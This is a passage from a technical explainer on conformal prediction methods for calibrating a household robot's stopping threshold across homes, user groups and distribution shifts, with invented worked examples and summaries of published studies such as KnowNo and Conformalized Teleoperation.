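HCP does not need the assumption that the number of labelled harmful actions in a home is independent of the home's risks, and data from a household robot could easily violate it. Suppose a one-month review finds 40 harmful actions in each busy home and four in each quiet one, and half of all homes are quiet. With o = 5, the selection step keeps only the busy homes, but new quiet homes also reach five labels eventually. If the resulting threshold misses 10% of harmful actions in busy homes and 30% in quiet ones, the average is 20%. A quota of 40 per home avoids this problem, because a number that is the same in every home cannot depend on the home's risks.

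Mallick and colleagues simulated violations in which a group's size was correlated with its typical outcome. With correlations of up to 0.75 and a 90% target, the lowest coverage was 89.1%, which is within sampling error of the target. But the group sizes had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about five, so they varied much less than those of busy and quiet homes. Group size was also correlated with the level of the outcome, not directly with how often the method missed.

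### Results with 20 reference groups

The main simulation had 20 reference groups of 21 observations each. Each group's outcomes were shifted by an amount that could not be predicted from the features and had a standard deviation of 5. Both methods used half of the groups for training. At α = 0.05, HCP's intervals were always infinite, but GHCP's were finite from o = 14 labels onward, because the weight at infinity then falls to 7/(10 × 14) = 5%. With 20 labels, GHCP's coverage was 95%.

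A simpler method would need fewer labels. If every calibration home has at least o + 1 episodes, the manufacturer can keep only the first o + 1 from each and use the version of HCP for known lengths, with o + 1 as the length. Only one score is then unknown. For o = 5 in this simulation, the weight at infinity would be 1/(11 × 4) = 2.3%, so the interval would be finite after five labels instead of 14. The method also avoids the random draw and the assumption about numbers, as long as the manufacturer reviews every calibration home until it has o + 1 episodes. But it discards data. In the running example it would use four scores per home instead of 38, which makes T less precise, so it is mainly useful when there are few homes.

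At α = 0.1 both methods gave finite intervals. The table also shows the results for the California income data.

| Labels from the new group | Simulation: coverage | Simulation: width | Width without adapting the score | California: coverage | California: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP (uses none) | 92.6% | 33.5 | – | 98.3% | $531,277 |
| 0 | 92.4% | 34.2 | 34.2 | 98.3% | $523,195 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 27.5 | 32.2 | 97.0% | $315,773 |
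| 10 | 91.8% | 21.2 | 30.8 | 96.3% | $247,714 |
| 15 | 91.0% | 17.5 | 29.5 | 95.0% | $200,557 |
| 20 | 89.3% | 13.6 | 26.7 | 93.8% | $174,906 |

In the simulation, 20 labels reduced the width by 60%, but by only 22% without step 3, so most of the benefit came from learning the group's hidden shift. The labels would still have helped with a better general model, since they reduced the width by 59% even when Mallick and colleagues used the best possible predictor based on the features.

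Interval width also depends on how strongly the prediction adapts to the first labels. The default rule mixes the general prediction with the average of the group's first h outcomes, and with five labels it gives that average a weight of only 1/6. In a variant with random group sizes, raising the weight from 1/7 to 6/7 narrowed the intervals at five labels from 28.6 to 9.0. In another simulation, without hidden shifts and with the best possible predictor, the same change widened the intervals from 4.4 to 5.7. A manufacturer can choose the weight by testing it on the training homes.

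On the income data, GHCP's intervals with 20 labels from the new area were 67% narrower than HCP's, largely because HCP is very cautious with only ten calibration groups. At α = 0.2, where HCP is less cautious, the reduction was 26%. A manufacturer with 50 calibration homes may therefore see a smaller reduction than 67%. Repeated drawing, an older method from Dunn and colleagues, had an average width of $247,917 without any labels from the new area, and GHCP needed ten labels to match it. At α = 0.1, GHCP's intervals with 20 labels were 17% narrower than those from a threshold based on the same 20 labels alone.

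### Rescaling each home's scores

Duchi and colleagues use the first labels to estimate how large a home's scores tend to be:

1. Take the labelled examples from the new home, and draw the same number at random from each calibration home.
2. In each home, compute a high quantile of these scores. This is the home's scale factor.
3. Divide each calibration home's other scores by its factor, and compute the home's threshold from the results.
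4. Take the quantile across homes, as in the ordinary most-homes method, and multiply it by the new home's factor.

Suppose the quantile across homes is 1.5. If the new home's factor is 0.2, T is 0.3 and the robot stops when the predicted harm probability is 70% or more. If the factor is 0.5, T is 0.75 and the robot stops at 25% or more. If the factor is 0.7, T exceeds 1 and the robot always stops. Five labels may by chance give too low a factor, but this also happens in the calibration homes, which raises the quantile across homes. The most-homes guarantee therefore still holds for the new home's other episodes.

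Duchi and colleagues used 30 labels per electrode and 20 per camera trap, and set the factor at the 95% quantile of the scores. Under the usual rule, this is the highest score in both cases. With fewer than 19 labels, the rule would give an infinite factor, so a home with five labels needs a lower quantile and could use the highest of its five scores. In both datasets, rescaling reduced the average size of the prediction sets and kept the required coverage. On the electrode data, it helped at moderate values of α but hardly at all when α was close to zero.

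They also rescaled HCP, which again gave smaller sets. But for that test they computed each factor from all the data in the new environment rather than from 20 labels, so the result shows only what a perfect factor could achieve.

### Learning to predict a home's threshold

A manufacturer can also train a second model to predict a home's threshold from its first few scores. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, introduced this approach for machine-learning tasks, which play the role of homes. On training tasks, the second model learns to predict the 1 − α quantile of a task's scores from k labelled examples. Its predictions carry no guarantee, so Fisch and colleagues correct them on separate calibration tasks. Write q_i for the predicted threshold of task i, F_i(t) for the share of its scores at or below t, and K for the number of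 calibration tasks. The correction is the smallest λ for which

(1/(K + 1)) Σ F_i(q_i + λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and the new task's threshold is its own prediction plus λ.

This method is HCP applied to the differences s − q_i, so it has HCP's average-home guarantee and needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration homes, however many labels the new home has. As with HCP, the guarantee still holds when dangerous homes supply more episodes, provided that every calibration home has more than k episodes. Subtracting a home's average score is a very simple case of the same method.

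The experiments tested recognising new kinds of objects in photographs, recognising new relations between people or things in text, and predicting chemical activity. The first two tasks had ten possible answers, with 16 labelled examples and a separate threshold for each answer. The chemical task had 16 examples in total. Sixteen examples are too few to set an ordinary threshold for a 95% target, so the baseline returned all ten answers in the first two tasks and an infinite interval in the chemical task. The learned thresholds gave an average of 3.8 answers for photographs and 1.7 for text, both with 95% coverage, and finite intervals with 97% coverage for the chemical task. The advantage was smaller at lower targets, where 16 examples are enough for an ordinary threshold. For photographs, the learned thresholds gave 2.9 answers at a 90% target, compared with 4.2 for the baseline, and 1.9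 at 80%, compared with 2.4.

Fisch and colleagues also give a stricter version with its own δ, which accounts for the chance that the examples from the calibration tasks are unrepresentative. This δ differs from the one in the most-homes guarantee because it does not limit the share of new tasks with a high miss rate.

Later work has tried to use even less information. *CAOS* (Waldron, 2026) combines predictors that each learn from a single labelled example, and calibrates them by leaving out one example at a time. The method has a proof of average coverage, and it gave much smaller prediction sets than split conformal prediction for locating facial features and classifying text. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses no labels from the new setting. Its method learns from many network conditions how to reweight old calibration data for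 a new one, so its coverage depends on how good the learned weights are.

Learning across tasks can also do harm when the tasks have little in common. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on six tasks to detect from a language model's internal activity whether its answer was true, then tested them on a seventh. Their average recall, the share of relevant cases they found, was 0.52 with default thresholds and 0.56 with ordinary conformal calibration, but only 0.24 with Park and colleagues' 2022 multi-task method. The underlying problem was that the score did not rank answers reliably on the new task, which no threshold can correct. In a home where the model's score does not reliably separate dangerous actions from safe ones, a few labels may reveal the problem, but the only protection is to stop more often.

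### From no labels to a threshold of its own

The following timeline uses invented scores and α = 0.1. The robot attempts 500 actions a day, and the family reviews recordings of 50 chosen at random. If 1% of actions are harmful, the family finds one every two days on average.

| Day | Harmful actions labelled | Source of the threshold | T | Robot stops at a harm probability of | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
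| 0 | 0 | HCP | 0.62 | 38% | Average new home |
| 10 | 5 | HCP, after subtracting each home's average score | 0.14 + 0.31 = 0.45 | 55% | Average new home |
| 18 | 9 | This home's highest score | 0.37 | 63% | This home |
| 38 | 19 | This home's 18th smallest score | 0.34 | 66% | This home |
| 80 | 40 | This home's 37th smallest score | 0.30 | 70% | This home |

On day 10, the five scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.14, which average 0.14. For each calibration home, the manufacturer subtracts the average of the first five scores from each of the other 35. HCP on these differences gives 0.31, so T is 0.14 + 0.31 = 0.45. If the new home's five scores had averaged 0.40, T would have risen to 0.71 and the robot would have stopped more often than on day 0.

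The home can have its own threshold from day 18, but switching immediately is risky, because a threshold from nine episodes has a 13% chance of missing more than 20% of harmful actions. With 19 episodes, the chance is 8%. The manufacturer could keep the adapted shared threshold for longer, or use the larger of the two, which preserves both guarantees. It should not use the smaller one, because each threshold may miss up to 10% of harmful actions, and if they miss different ones, the smaller could miss up to 20%. For the same reason, the manufacturer should decide in advance how many labels trigger the switch, without looking at the scores.

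GHCP makes the switch automatically. When the new home has 40 labelled episodes (o = 40), no calibration home has more, so the method uses 20 of the new home's episodes to adapt the score and calibrates on the other 20.

After the switch, data from other homes can still help define the score, as in Bersson and Hoff's method from *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (2022). For a subject with some observations, Dunn and colleagues predict from the subject's own average, pulled towards the average of all subjects. The pull is stronger when the subject's own average is less certain. They prove that the coverage guarantee still holds.

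### Labels that come only from stops

In the timeline, the family reviews a random sample of actions. The manufacturer can get labels with less effort from the robot's own questions, by recording an action as harmful whenever the robot stops to ask and the family rejects it. But the robot stops only when s is at most T, so these labels never include a miss.

Suppose T catches 90% of harmful actions, and the manufacturer sets a new T from a large number of these labels. The records never include the harmful actions that T misses, so the new T catches 90% of the actions that the old one caught, or 81% of all harmful actions. If the manufacturer repeats this with new labels each time, the share falls to 73%, 66% and then 59%.

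Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study the same feedback loop in systems that learn the right answer only if it was in their prediction set. If the robot used their method, it would start by stopping on everything and then only lower T. It would count each miss as a score at the current threshold and add a safety margin to T for sampling error, so that with high probability T would never fall below the ideal value. In tests on image classification, document retrieval and auctions, with 10,000 rounds and a 90% target, the method kept its coverage. Two simpler methods that learned only from the visible labels fell short in all three.

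The solution is hard to use in a single home. If it is set up for 1,000 harmful actions, the margin after t of them is √(ln(1,000)/t), which exceeds 10% until t reaches about 690. At α = 0.1, the robot would have to stop on every action until then. The method also requires every miss to be detected, even if its score stays unknown, and in a home nobody may notice a miss. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this work to data that change over time, but it also relies on the labels of covered cases.

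Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the system gets no feedback on the decisions it makes on its own. In each round it either makes a prediction or, with a fixed probability ε, asks for the label. Weighting each label by 1/ε gives an unbiased estimate of how well every candidate threshold would have done, including ones the system never used. Over n rounds, it asks in a fraction n^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. Its expected coverage falls short of a chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. With 100 candidate thresholds, their regret bound implies a shortfall of at most 5.3 percentage points after a million rounds. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 53 points, which is too loose to be informative.

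This guarantee counts all predictions, so for a robot it would mostly measure performance on harmless actions. The random sampling is useful, though. If the family reviews 10% of all actions, chosen at random regardless of score or whether the robot stopped, the harmful actions in the sample are representative and the ordinary conformal guarantees apply to them. The manufacturer could also include the labels from stops and count each miss found in the sample ten times. With 85 caught and 15 missed harmful actions, the family would find an average of 1.5 misses, counted as 15. That estimate is unbiased but very noisy in one home, and it does not have the conformal guarantee.

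Corrections that people volunteer are not a random sample either. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) combines occasional human interventions with the robot's requests for help. When a person teaching a robot to wipe a whiteboard switched from straight lines to a zigzag, the robot's calibrated uncertainty rose and it asked for more help, while two methods without such calibration did not detect the need for help. For a stopping threshold, however, families are most likely to report accidents they see. These are misses with high scores, so calibrating on them alone would set T too high and cause needless stops.

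## When the new home is not drawn from the calibration population

Suppose the 50 calibration homes are volunteers' flats, and only five of them have children. The customers live in larger houses, and 40% of their homes have children. The HCP threshold from the 50 flats is 0.62. It misses 6% of harmful actions in homes without children and 26% in homes with children. Among similar volunteers, the average miss rate would be 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 26% = 8%, which is within the 10% limit set by α = 0.1. Among the customers, it would be 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 26% = 14%, which is above the limit.

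HCP's proof requires the new home to be exchangeable with the calibration homes, and a customer's house is not exchangeable with a volunteer's flat. The most-homes guarantee fails for the same reason, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not help. The available remedies depend on whether the manufacturer knows what share of its customers belongs to each group, knows only which groups exist, or has unlabelled recordings from one particular home.

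### Known groups in new proportions

A manufacturer that knows the customers' proportions can weight the calibration homes to match them. Bhattacharyya and Barber analyse this method in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024). Write q_g for the share of customers in group g, and n_g for the number of calibration homes in that group. Adapted to homes, the method has two steps:

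1. Give every calibration home in group g the weight q_g/n_g, spread equally over its episodes. If a group has no calibration homes, put its whole weight q_g at infinity.
2. Set T to the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores, as in HCP.

| | Homes without children | Homes with children |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration homes | 45 | 5 |
| Share of calibration homes | 90% | 10% |
| Share of customers | 60% | 40% |
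| Weight per home if all count equally | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Weight per home with group weighting | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Miss rate at T = 0.62 | 6% | 26% |
| Miss rate at T = 0.71 | 4% | 19% |

Each home with children now counts six times as much as a home without. If this raises T to 0.71, the robot stops at a predicted harm probability of 29% instead of 38%, and the customers' average miss rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 19% = 10%. All homes share this threshold, so nobody has to find out which group a customer belongs to. But the guarantee only covers the average, and the miss rate in homes with children is 19%. A separate HCP threshold for homes with children would need at least nine of them at α = 0.1, and there are only five.

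The method puts no weight at infinity for the new home, and its guarantee is slightly weaker than HCP's:

miss rate ≤ α + max q_g/n_g,

where the maximum is over the groups with calibration homes. The proof compares the new home with the calibration homes in its own group. These homes are exchangeable, so swapping the new home with one of them does not change the probability of a miss. The swap replaces scores with a total weight of q_g/n_g, so it can shift the quantile by no more than that amount of probability. Bhattacharyya and Barber swap single scores and assume that the examples within a group are independent, which 40 episodes from one home are not. Swapping whole homes avoids that assumption and gives the same bound.

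In the example the largest weight is 8%, so the guaranteed limit is 18%. To guarantee 10%, the manufacturer would have to run the method at α = 0.02. Then at most ten of the 200 harmful actions from homes with children could score above T, even if no other harmful action did. Recruiting 20 homes with children and 30 without would make every weight 2% and lower the limit from 18% to 12%. This is the lowest possible limit for 50 homes, because the largest weight is smallest when the proportion of homes with children is the same in the calibration set as among customers.

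Bhattacharyya and Barber construct a case where the coverage loss is nearly as large as the extra term, so the term is not just a weakness of the proof. With five equally common groups and a single calibration score in one of them, coverage is 70% at an 80% target, however many scores the other groups have. They expect the loss in typical problems to depend more on the average group size than on the smallest.

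If the manufacturer does not know the customers' proportions, it can estimate them by asking m randomly chosen buyers whether they have children. This adds only 1/(m + 1) to the limit, or one percentage point for 99 buyers. With 99 answers the estimated share is typically off by about five points, but the increase is smaller because the bound averages over surveys as well as calibration sets, and overestimates largely cancel underestimates. A manufacturer that runs one survey and ships one threshold may still exceed the limit.

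*Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) covers new groups whose features, including numerical ones such as floor area, follow a different distribution from those of the calibration groups. The method draws one observation from each calibration group and weights it by how common that group's features are among new groups relative to calibration groups. It uses the weights to limit false discoveries when selecting cases, not to set a stopping threshold.

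### Volunteers who differ from customers in the same group

Weighting by group corrects for recruitment bias only if the volunteers in each group resemble the customers in that group. Bhattacharyya and Barber give the example of a study in which some schools are more willing to take part than others. Their method corrects for the uneven participation because the study samples students at random within each school.

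Families are harder to sample in this way. Parents who volunteer for a robot study may have tidier homes or more time to supervise their children than parents who buy the robot to save time. Suppose T = 0.71 misses 19% of harmful actions in the volunteers' homes with children but 30% in the customers' homes with children. The customers' average is then 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 30% = 14.4%, even though the weights are correct.

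Splitting the groups further, for example by number of children or home size, can remove some of this difference, but each split leaves fewer calibration homes per group. If only one of the 50 homes has three or more children but 10% of customers do, that home has a weight of 10%, and the guaranteed limit is at least 20%.

### An unknown future mix

If the manufacturer doesn't know who will buy the robot next year, it can choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate at or below 10% in every known group. The overall miss rate is an average of the group rates, so it is also at most 10%, whatever the proportions of the groups. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) develops this approach for data from several sources, such as hospitals or regions. Its method computes a prediction set for each source and takes their union.

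The robot therefore stops whenever any group's threshold would make it stop. If all groups use the same harm model, the robot uses the largest threshold. This rule works even when a home's group is unknown because it considers all groups, whereas the earlier rule for overlapping groups considered only those the home belongs to.

Suppose the manufacturer has recruited enough homes of both kinds, and the threshold is 0.52 for homes without children and 0.83 for homes with children. Every robot then uses 0.83 and stops at a predicted harm probability of 17%. In homes without children, the robot might miss only 2% of harmful actions, but it would interrupt the residents much more often than it would at 0.52. If only five of the calibration homes had children, the threshold for that group would be infinite, and every robot would have to use it. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective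 Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem a worst-group bottleneck.

Yang and Jin make the prediction sets smaller by changing the score. For each input, their score is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the sources' models give to a label, with more weight on sources that are harder to cover at that input. They prove that the resulting sets approach the smallest possible size as the data grow, and that coverage in every source holds even if the weights are poorly estimated.

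In a simulation with three sources, six possible labels and a 90% target, these sets were 34% smaller than the plain union. In a similar simulation with numerical predictions, the intervals were about 22% narrower. Yang and Jin also predicted wealth from satellite images of urban and rural areas. Calibrating on only one kind of area gave coverage as low as about 60%, while their method kept coverage close to 90% in the worse-covered kind. Each simulated source had about 250 calibration examples, but most of a manufacturer's groups would contain far fewer homes.

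It is often simpler to ask customers during set-up whether children live in the home, so that the robot can use the threshold for the matching group. The robust method is useful when customers prefer not to answer or when their answers soon go out of date.

### Inferring the group from what the robot sees

A robot that sees toys and a stair gate has good evidence that it is in a home with children. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use such evidence to choose the weights. They train a second classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that a case comes from known subpopulation k. T is then the smallest t for which

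Σ λ_k · m_k(t)/(n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where subpopulation k has n_k calibration scores and m_k(t) of them are at most t. One version computes the probabilities separately for each case. Another averages them over a batch of cases from the new environment and uses one threshold for the whole batch.

The guarantees require different things of the classifier:

- For the case-by-case version, it is enough that the classifier gives the true probabilities. A weaker condition, called multicalibration, is also enough. In every possible environment, among all cases to which the classifier gives a 70% probability of being from a home with children, 70% must be from such homes.
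- For the batch version, only the average probability has to be right in every possible environment, a condition called multiaccuracy.

Wang and colleagues consider multiaccuracy easy to satisfy, partly because earlier research found that well-trained models tend to be close to multicalibrated. It may be difficult to satisfy for homes. Suppose an ordinary-looking living room is equally common in homes with and without children. In a town where 10% of customers have children, the correct probability that a home with this room has children is 10%, and in a town where 90% do, it is 90%. No fixed classifier can give both answers. Multiaccuracy is therefore realistic only if the input nearly always reveals the group. A week of recordings from the whole home might reveal it, but one image of a living room won't.

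The main experiment used photographs from 26 domains, each with three related object classes. Wang and colleagues created 100 test environments by mixing the domains in random proportions, and set a 95% coverage target. Ordinary calibration missed the target in some environments. Calibrating for the hardest domain met it everywhere but was far too cautious. Both classifier-based versions met the target in all 100 environments with little excess coverage. The object classes differed between domains, so a photograph usually contained strong evidence of its domain, which favours the method.

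A third version uses no group labels. It keeps the calibration cases that most resemble the new one, such as the most similar 10%, and gives closer matches more weight. It reached the target in most environments, but it has no proof of coverage. Wang and colleagues also used it to detect false answers from a language model, calibrating only on false answers, much as the robot calibrates only on harmful actions. The share of false answers detected varied less across mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions than it did with ordinary calibration.

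### Reweighting towards one home

A home can also differ from the others in ways that no list of groups describes. The robot can record what it sees there before anyone labels an action. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, can use these recordings to weight the calibration data so that it resembles data from the new home.

Let x be the input to the harm model, and let w(x) be the frequency of x in the new home divided by its frequency in the calibration data. Each calibration score gets the weight w(x), and the new action's weight is assigned to a score of infinity. The guarantee is exact if w is known and inputs relate to harm in the same way everywhere, an assumption called covariate shift. A classifier trained to distinguish the new home's inputs from the calibration inputs can estimate w.

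The robot calibrates only on harmful actions, while the unlabelled recordings mix harmful and harmless ones. The weights w(x) still work under covariate shift, where an input x is equally likely to be harmful in both places. The frequency ratio of x among harmful actions is then w(x) times a constant, which cancels when the weights are divided by their total.

A large difference between the homes makes the data much less informative. Suppose the manufacturer uses one harmful action from each of the 50 homes, and five of them happened near stairs. In the new home, 80% of comparable situations are near stairs. The five episodes get a weight of 80%/10% = 8 each, and the other 45 get 20%/90% = 0.22. The effective sample size is

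n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw² = 50²/322 ≈ 8.

When the robot acts near stairs, the new action's share of the total weight is 8/(50 + 8) = 14%. This is more than α = 0.1, so T is infinite and the robot stops on every action there.

Errors in the weights can also reduce coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber cite a bound by Lei and Candès: when the weights are scaled to average 1, coverage falls by at most half the average error. An average error of 0.2 could therefore reduce coverage by up to ten percentage points.

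*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) limits how large the weights can become and chooses them so that the weighted calibration inputs resemble the new inputs on average. An extended version also leaves out new inputs that have too few similar calibration examples and applies the coverage guarantee only to the rest. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the method's gap between actual and target coverage was less than half that of existing methods. A household robot could stop on every action whose input is left out, which would prevent misses on those inputs.

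### Combining many homes for the benefit of one

With data from several homes, the manufacturer can reweight each home separately and then combine the results. Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*, do this without collecting the data in one place. Their method, PFWCP, has four steps:

1. Each home weights its scores to resemble the target home and computes its effective sample size.
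2. Each home computes a threshold from its weighted scores.
3. A server takes a quantile of these thresholds, in which homes with larger effective sample sizes count for more.
4. The levels of the two quantiles come from a simulation that treats each home's coverage as a Beta distribution based on its effective sample size.

The guarantee is only asymptotic. It holds as the number of examples in every home grows, if the weights are correct and bounded and if the homes differ only by covariate shift.

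Vejling and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets with 11 agents, which correspond to homes. Each agent had 100 calibration examples, and the target was 90% coverage.

| Method | Average coverage across the nine datasets | Typical deviation of one calibration set from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Target agent's own 100 examples | 89.2% to 89.8% | 2.5 to 2.7 points |
| All agents, quantile of quantiles without weights | 84.2% to 90.2% | 1.4 to 5.8 points |
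| PFWCP | 90.3% to 92.0% | 1.6 to 2.9 points |
| PFWCP, one threshold per agent sent in advance | 88.2% to 90.3% | 1.4 to 2.8 points |

PFWCP had a smaller typical deviation than using the target agent's own data in seven of the nine datasets. But PFWCP also used the target agent's 100 labelled examples, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for a home without labels.

MS-RLCP, the method in *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026), chooses one source for each new case instead of combining them all. It first adds a little random noise to the new input, then picks the source with the most training inputs near the resulting point. It calibrates on that source, giving nearby examples more weight. If the robot is about to carry a pan past a high chair, for example, the method would calibrate on the home with the most training examples of similar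 situations. Because of the noise, two identical actions can have different thresholds.

The method assumes covariate shift and requires every kind of input in the new home to occur in at least one source. The new home doesn't have to be a mixture of the old ones. The coverage bound subtracts three terms from 1 − α: one for the size of the smallest source, one for how quickly the relative frequency of inputs changes within a neighbourhood, and the probability that the new input lies in a poorly represented region. In the version with neighbourhoods of fixed radius, a region counts as poorly represented if every source has at most a share

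2√(2 ln(2Kn)/n)

of its inputs there, where K is the number of sources and n is the smallest number of training inputs in any source. With 50 homes and 20 training inputs each, this share is 174%, so every region is poorly represented and the bound is empty. With 1,000 inputs per home it is 30%, which is still too high for the small neighbourhoods that the second term requires.

The method performed much better in tests than the bound suggests. In simulations with ten sources of 5,000 observations each, coverage stayed close to the 90% target even when the test population was not a mixture of the sources. On satellite images from five world regions, Hore and colleagues measured 88.6% coverage, with a median prediction set of about seven of the 62 labels. On health survey data, coverage was 89.4% to 89.8% overall and 88.1% to 88.3% for white respondents. The test cases in both real datasets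 were a mixture of the sources, so only the simulations tested the method on populations that were not.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting cannot make up for situations missing from the calibration data, whether they come from an update to the robot or from a new kind of home. Suppose 12% of customers live in farmhouses and none of the calibration homes is a farmhouse. Group weighting puts 12% of the weight at infinity, so T is infinite for α = 0.1. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that, for numerical predictions, any method with a distribution-free guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length if the missing groups make up more than α of the population. This is because the calibration data look the same whatever happens in those groups. If farmhouses made up 6% of customers, T could be finite, but it would have to cover 90/94 = 95.7% of the weight of the other homes.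 A manufacturer that can identify farmhouses during set-up can use an infinite threshold only for them.

A change in how inputs relate to harm is harder to notice. Suppose a child in the new home has a severe peanut allergy, and the robot often leaves an open jar of peanut butter on the table. The scene looks the same as in the calibration homes, where it was harmless. The input frequencies have not changed, so every weight is 1 and T does not change. Suppose such actions make up 30% of the harmful actions in this home. If the robot misses 90% of them and 10% of the rest, its miss rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%.

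No analysis of unlabelled recordings can rule this out. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs populations that look identical without labels but require different thresholds, so only labels from the new population can distinguish them. In the allergy case, the remedy is either to give the harm model the missing information or to label actions in that home and adapt the threshold.

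### Which assumptions unlabelled data can test

| Assumption | Can the manufacturer check it without harm labels? |
|---|---|
| The customers' group proportions are right | Yes, by surveying a random sample of buyers |
| The calibration data include every kind of home | Only for features that someone has recorded |
| The new home's inputs overlap with the calibration inputs | Yes, by looking for new inputs without close matches and for a small effective sample size |
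| The estimated weights are right | Partly, by checking that the weighted calibration inputs resemble fresh inputs from the new home |
| Volunteers resemble customers in the same group | Only in what the robot sees, not in what is harmful |
| The same input is equally likely to be harmful everywhere | No |

A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If the model predicts harm for 3% of actions in the new home and 1% in the calibration homes, the inputs have clearly changed. Even if both figures are 1%, the new home may still differ in a way the model's predictions don't reflect, as with the child with the allergy.

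To test the last two assumptions fully, the manufacturer needs labelled actions from customers' homes. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a labelled sample from the new population for this purpose. If the manufacturer chooses customers at random and all of them take part, their homes can replace the volunteers' homes as the calibration set, and HCP's guarantee then applies to other customers.

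If some customers refuse to take part, the recruitment bias returns. To be safe, the manufacturer can treat those customers as a missing group. If 5% refuse, T has to cover 90/95 = 94.7% of harmful actions among those who take part, which requires at least 18 homes. If more than 10% refuse, T is infinite unless the manufacturer assumes that the refusers' homes resemble the others.

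## What robot studies have counted as one calibration example

A conformal bound applies to one new example of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. This means a new instruction if the developer calibrated on instructions, or a new home if the developer calibrated on homes. Robotics researchers have counted anything from a single push of a joystick to a whole outdoor environment as one example.

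### Planners that ask for help

An early application was to robots whose plans come from a language model. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, call their method KnowNo. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" while a metal bowl and a plastic bowl stand on the counter. KnowNo then takes four steps:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and writes four possible actions, A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here".
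2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. Every option with a probability of at least 1 − T enters the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

Ren and colleagues counted one scenario as one example, consisting of a scene, an instruction and the user's actual wish. Its score is 1 minus the probability of the option the user meant, much like the household robot's score. They calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label. They used the Beta distribution of coverage to be 99% confident that their one calibration set would give at least the target coverage. For a target of 85%, that means calibrating at a miss rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

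When a task has several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore count the whole sequence as one example and give it the score of its worst step. If that score is at most T, so is every other step's score, and the set contains the right option at every step. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The plan was right in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, but the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

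In another test, a mobile robot fetched objects and sorted rubbish in an office kitchen. The plan was right in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. They also assume that the text describes the scene correctly and that people answer the robot's questions faithfully.

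*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) kept the unit and the 400 calibration examples but changed how the model arrives at its probabilities. Before answering, the model retrieves the three most similar tasks from a store of 400 worked examples, each with an explanation of why certain options were valid. This is meant to rank the options better, so that the robot asks fewer needless questions at the same coverage. The store and the calibration set must not overlap, or the model could retrieve the answer to a calibration example and T would be too low.

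Liang and colleagues also count errors that are not included in KnowNo's success rate. If a user asks for a soda and the set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the set counts as correct, although the robot will ask a foolish question. Their measures include how often the robot asks when the instruction was clear, and how often it is certain but wrong.

### Calibration to one user

An assistive robot arm may have seven joints, while its user has a joystick with two directions. A neural network can translate each push of the joystick into a movement of all seven joints, but different people mean different things by the same push. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) calibrate such a network to one person in *Conformalized Teleoperation*. For every push, the network predicts a range of movements that should contain the intended one 90% of the time.

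One example is a single push, and the method adjusts its error level after each one:

α_{t+1} = α_t + 0.005 × (0.1 − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the intended movement was outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the ranges that follow. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even if the user gets tired or changes habits, because the proof does not assume exchangeability. After N pushes, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 181/N. This bound is uninformative for the first 181 pushes and takes 3,620 pushes to fall to five percentage points. It covers only this user's sequence, so the count restarts with the next user. It also does not control when the misses happen, so they could all occur while the arm is closing on a cup.

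When one of the researchers demonstrated how to grasp a cup, the ranges contained the intended movement in 52.7% of cases without calibration and 92.6% with it. In a reaching task, a researcher played a second user who took very roundabout paths, and coverage rose from 68.8% to 90.2%. For three people who were new to this kind of control, coverage rose from below 10% towards 90% but did not reach it, because each had labelled only one short movement of the arm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the long run, while real use is finite.

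The adjustment requires the intended movement after every push. In the experiments, it came from recorded demonstrations. At home, the user would have to show the arm how all seven joints should have moved, which is what the joystick user finds difficult.

### A whole environment as one example

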